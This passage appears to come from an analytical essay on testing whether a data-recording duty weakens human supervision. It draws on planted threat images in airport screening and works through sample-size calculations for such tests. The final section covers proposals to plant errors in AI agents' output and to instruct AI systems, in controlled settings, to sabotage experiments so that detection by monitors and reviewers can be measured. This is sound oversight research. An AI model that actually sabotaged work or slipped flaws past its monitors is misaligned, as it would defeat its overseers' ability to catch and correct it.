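The researchers found that screeners who caught more of the planted images also caught more real items in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past them. But hit rates were lower in the covert tests, at 79 percent on average, so a screener who catches 90 percent of planted images probably catches a smaller share of real threats. One reason could be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners rated 34 percent of a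 sample of these images as having visible flaws or showing an unrealistic situation.

The airport data can't show false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of water. A screener who grew more suspicious of everything would look the same in the data as one who had learned to see better. The method also requires a second look at the same bag. A robot's overseer can't inspect pavement again once the robot has driven over it, so someone else has to watch the real video while a planted pedestrian is on the screen.

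### Testing the duty

To measure how much a recording duty impairs supervision, an employer should have the same overseers work with it on some days and without it on others. Half of them should start with the duty and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The employer should plant the same mix of events in both conditions and swap the sets between overseers, so that neither condition gets the easier events. Forms should open as they would on a normal shift.

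Some planted events should come at random times and others just after a form opens. The random events measure how much data collection impairs supervision on average, and those that follow a form measure the impairment at the worst moment. The employer should report the two results separately, because a combined score would depend on how many events of each kind the employer planted.

The test should record whether the overseer responded to each event and how long the response took. An average delay misleads if it leaves out missed events, so the share of events corrected before the deadline is a better summary. The employer also needs to plant harmless events, such as a pedestrian who walks up to the kerb and stops, to measure the false alarm rate.

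The number of dangerous events needed depends on how big a loss the employer wants to detect. For a fall in hits from 90 to 80 percent, the standard approximation is:

events per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80 percent. So the employer needs about 200 planted events with the duty and 200 without. At four events an hour, each condition takes 50 hours of watching, or five hours for each of ten overseers.

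Detecting smaller losses takes far more events. If overseers with a 90 percent hit rate lost 9 percent of their hits, as in the robot example, the test would need about 275 events per condition. For the 5 percent loss from two-second glances, it would need about 830. A company that plants 50 events and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether losses of this size occur.

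These figures assume that events are independent, but a tired or distracted overseer may miss several in a row. In their field study of longer sessions, Buser and colleagues accounted for this by grouping the planted images by screener and session. They attributed 9.9 percent of the variation in hits to differences between screeners and 3.4 percent to differences between sessions. Using the same overseers in both conditions largely removes the effect of differences between people. If sessions varied as much as they did at the airport and each contained ten planted events, the number of events needed would rise by roughly 30 percent, from 200 to about 260.

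A test of this size can compare the two conditions but not the individual overseers. Each of ten overseers would see only 20 events per condition, and based on the airport figures, a score from 20 events has a reliability of about 0.33. The lowest score would therefore mostly reflect bad luck, which makes it a poor reason to punish someone.

### Planted events change the watch

People find a larger share of rare targets when targets appear more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters and added extra trials that always contained a target and ended with feedback. In one experiment, the extra trials raised detection of the other targets from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone.

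Planted events could improve supervision as well as measure it, but the improvement may be narrow. In another of the experiments, students searched for two letters. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Overseers who often see planted pedestrians may therefore get better at spotting pedestrians but not at noticing a loose wheel.

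Planting events at the same rate in both conditions keeps a test of a recording duty fair, but both hit rates will probably be higher than on an ordinary shift, when almost nothing happens. An employer can reduce this problem by planting events less often, though the test must then run longer.

### Planted errors for people who supervise agents

Several proposals from 2026 would apply the method to AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a score can stop being a good measure once people work towards it.

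A single miss is weak evidence that an overseer's attention is fading. Someone who catches 90 percent of canaries and sees ten a week will miss at least one in about two weeks out of three. Offering a break after one miss does little harm, but if an employer required retraining after every miss, even its best overseers would soon have to retrain.

Two other proposals concern AI companies that use agents in their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies instruct an AI system, in a controlled setting, to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses, and report the percentage of these actions that their oversight detects. It rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate, because a company would need a closed-off copy of its research environment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across agents' work and measuring the share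 that neither AI monitors nor people find.

A combined figure like this shows how much gets through, but it could hide a drop in reviewers' performance caused by a data collection duty. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, its AI monitors catch 90 and its reviewers catch six of the remaining ten. The company then gives the reviewers a logging duty, and they catch only three of the ten. Overall detection falls from 96 to 93 percent, which could easily be mistaken for chance, although the reviewers now catch half as many of the flaws that reach them. To measure how much logging reduces the reviewers' detection rate, the company would have to count their catches separately and plant many more flaws that its AI monitors are known to miss.
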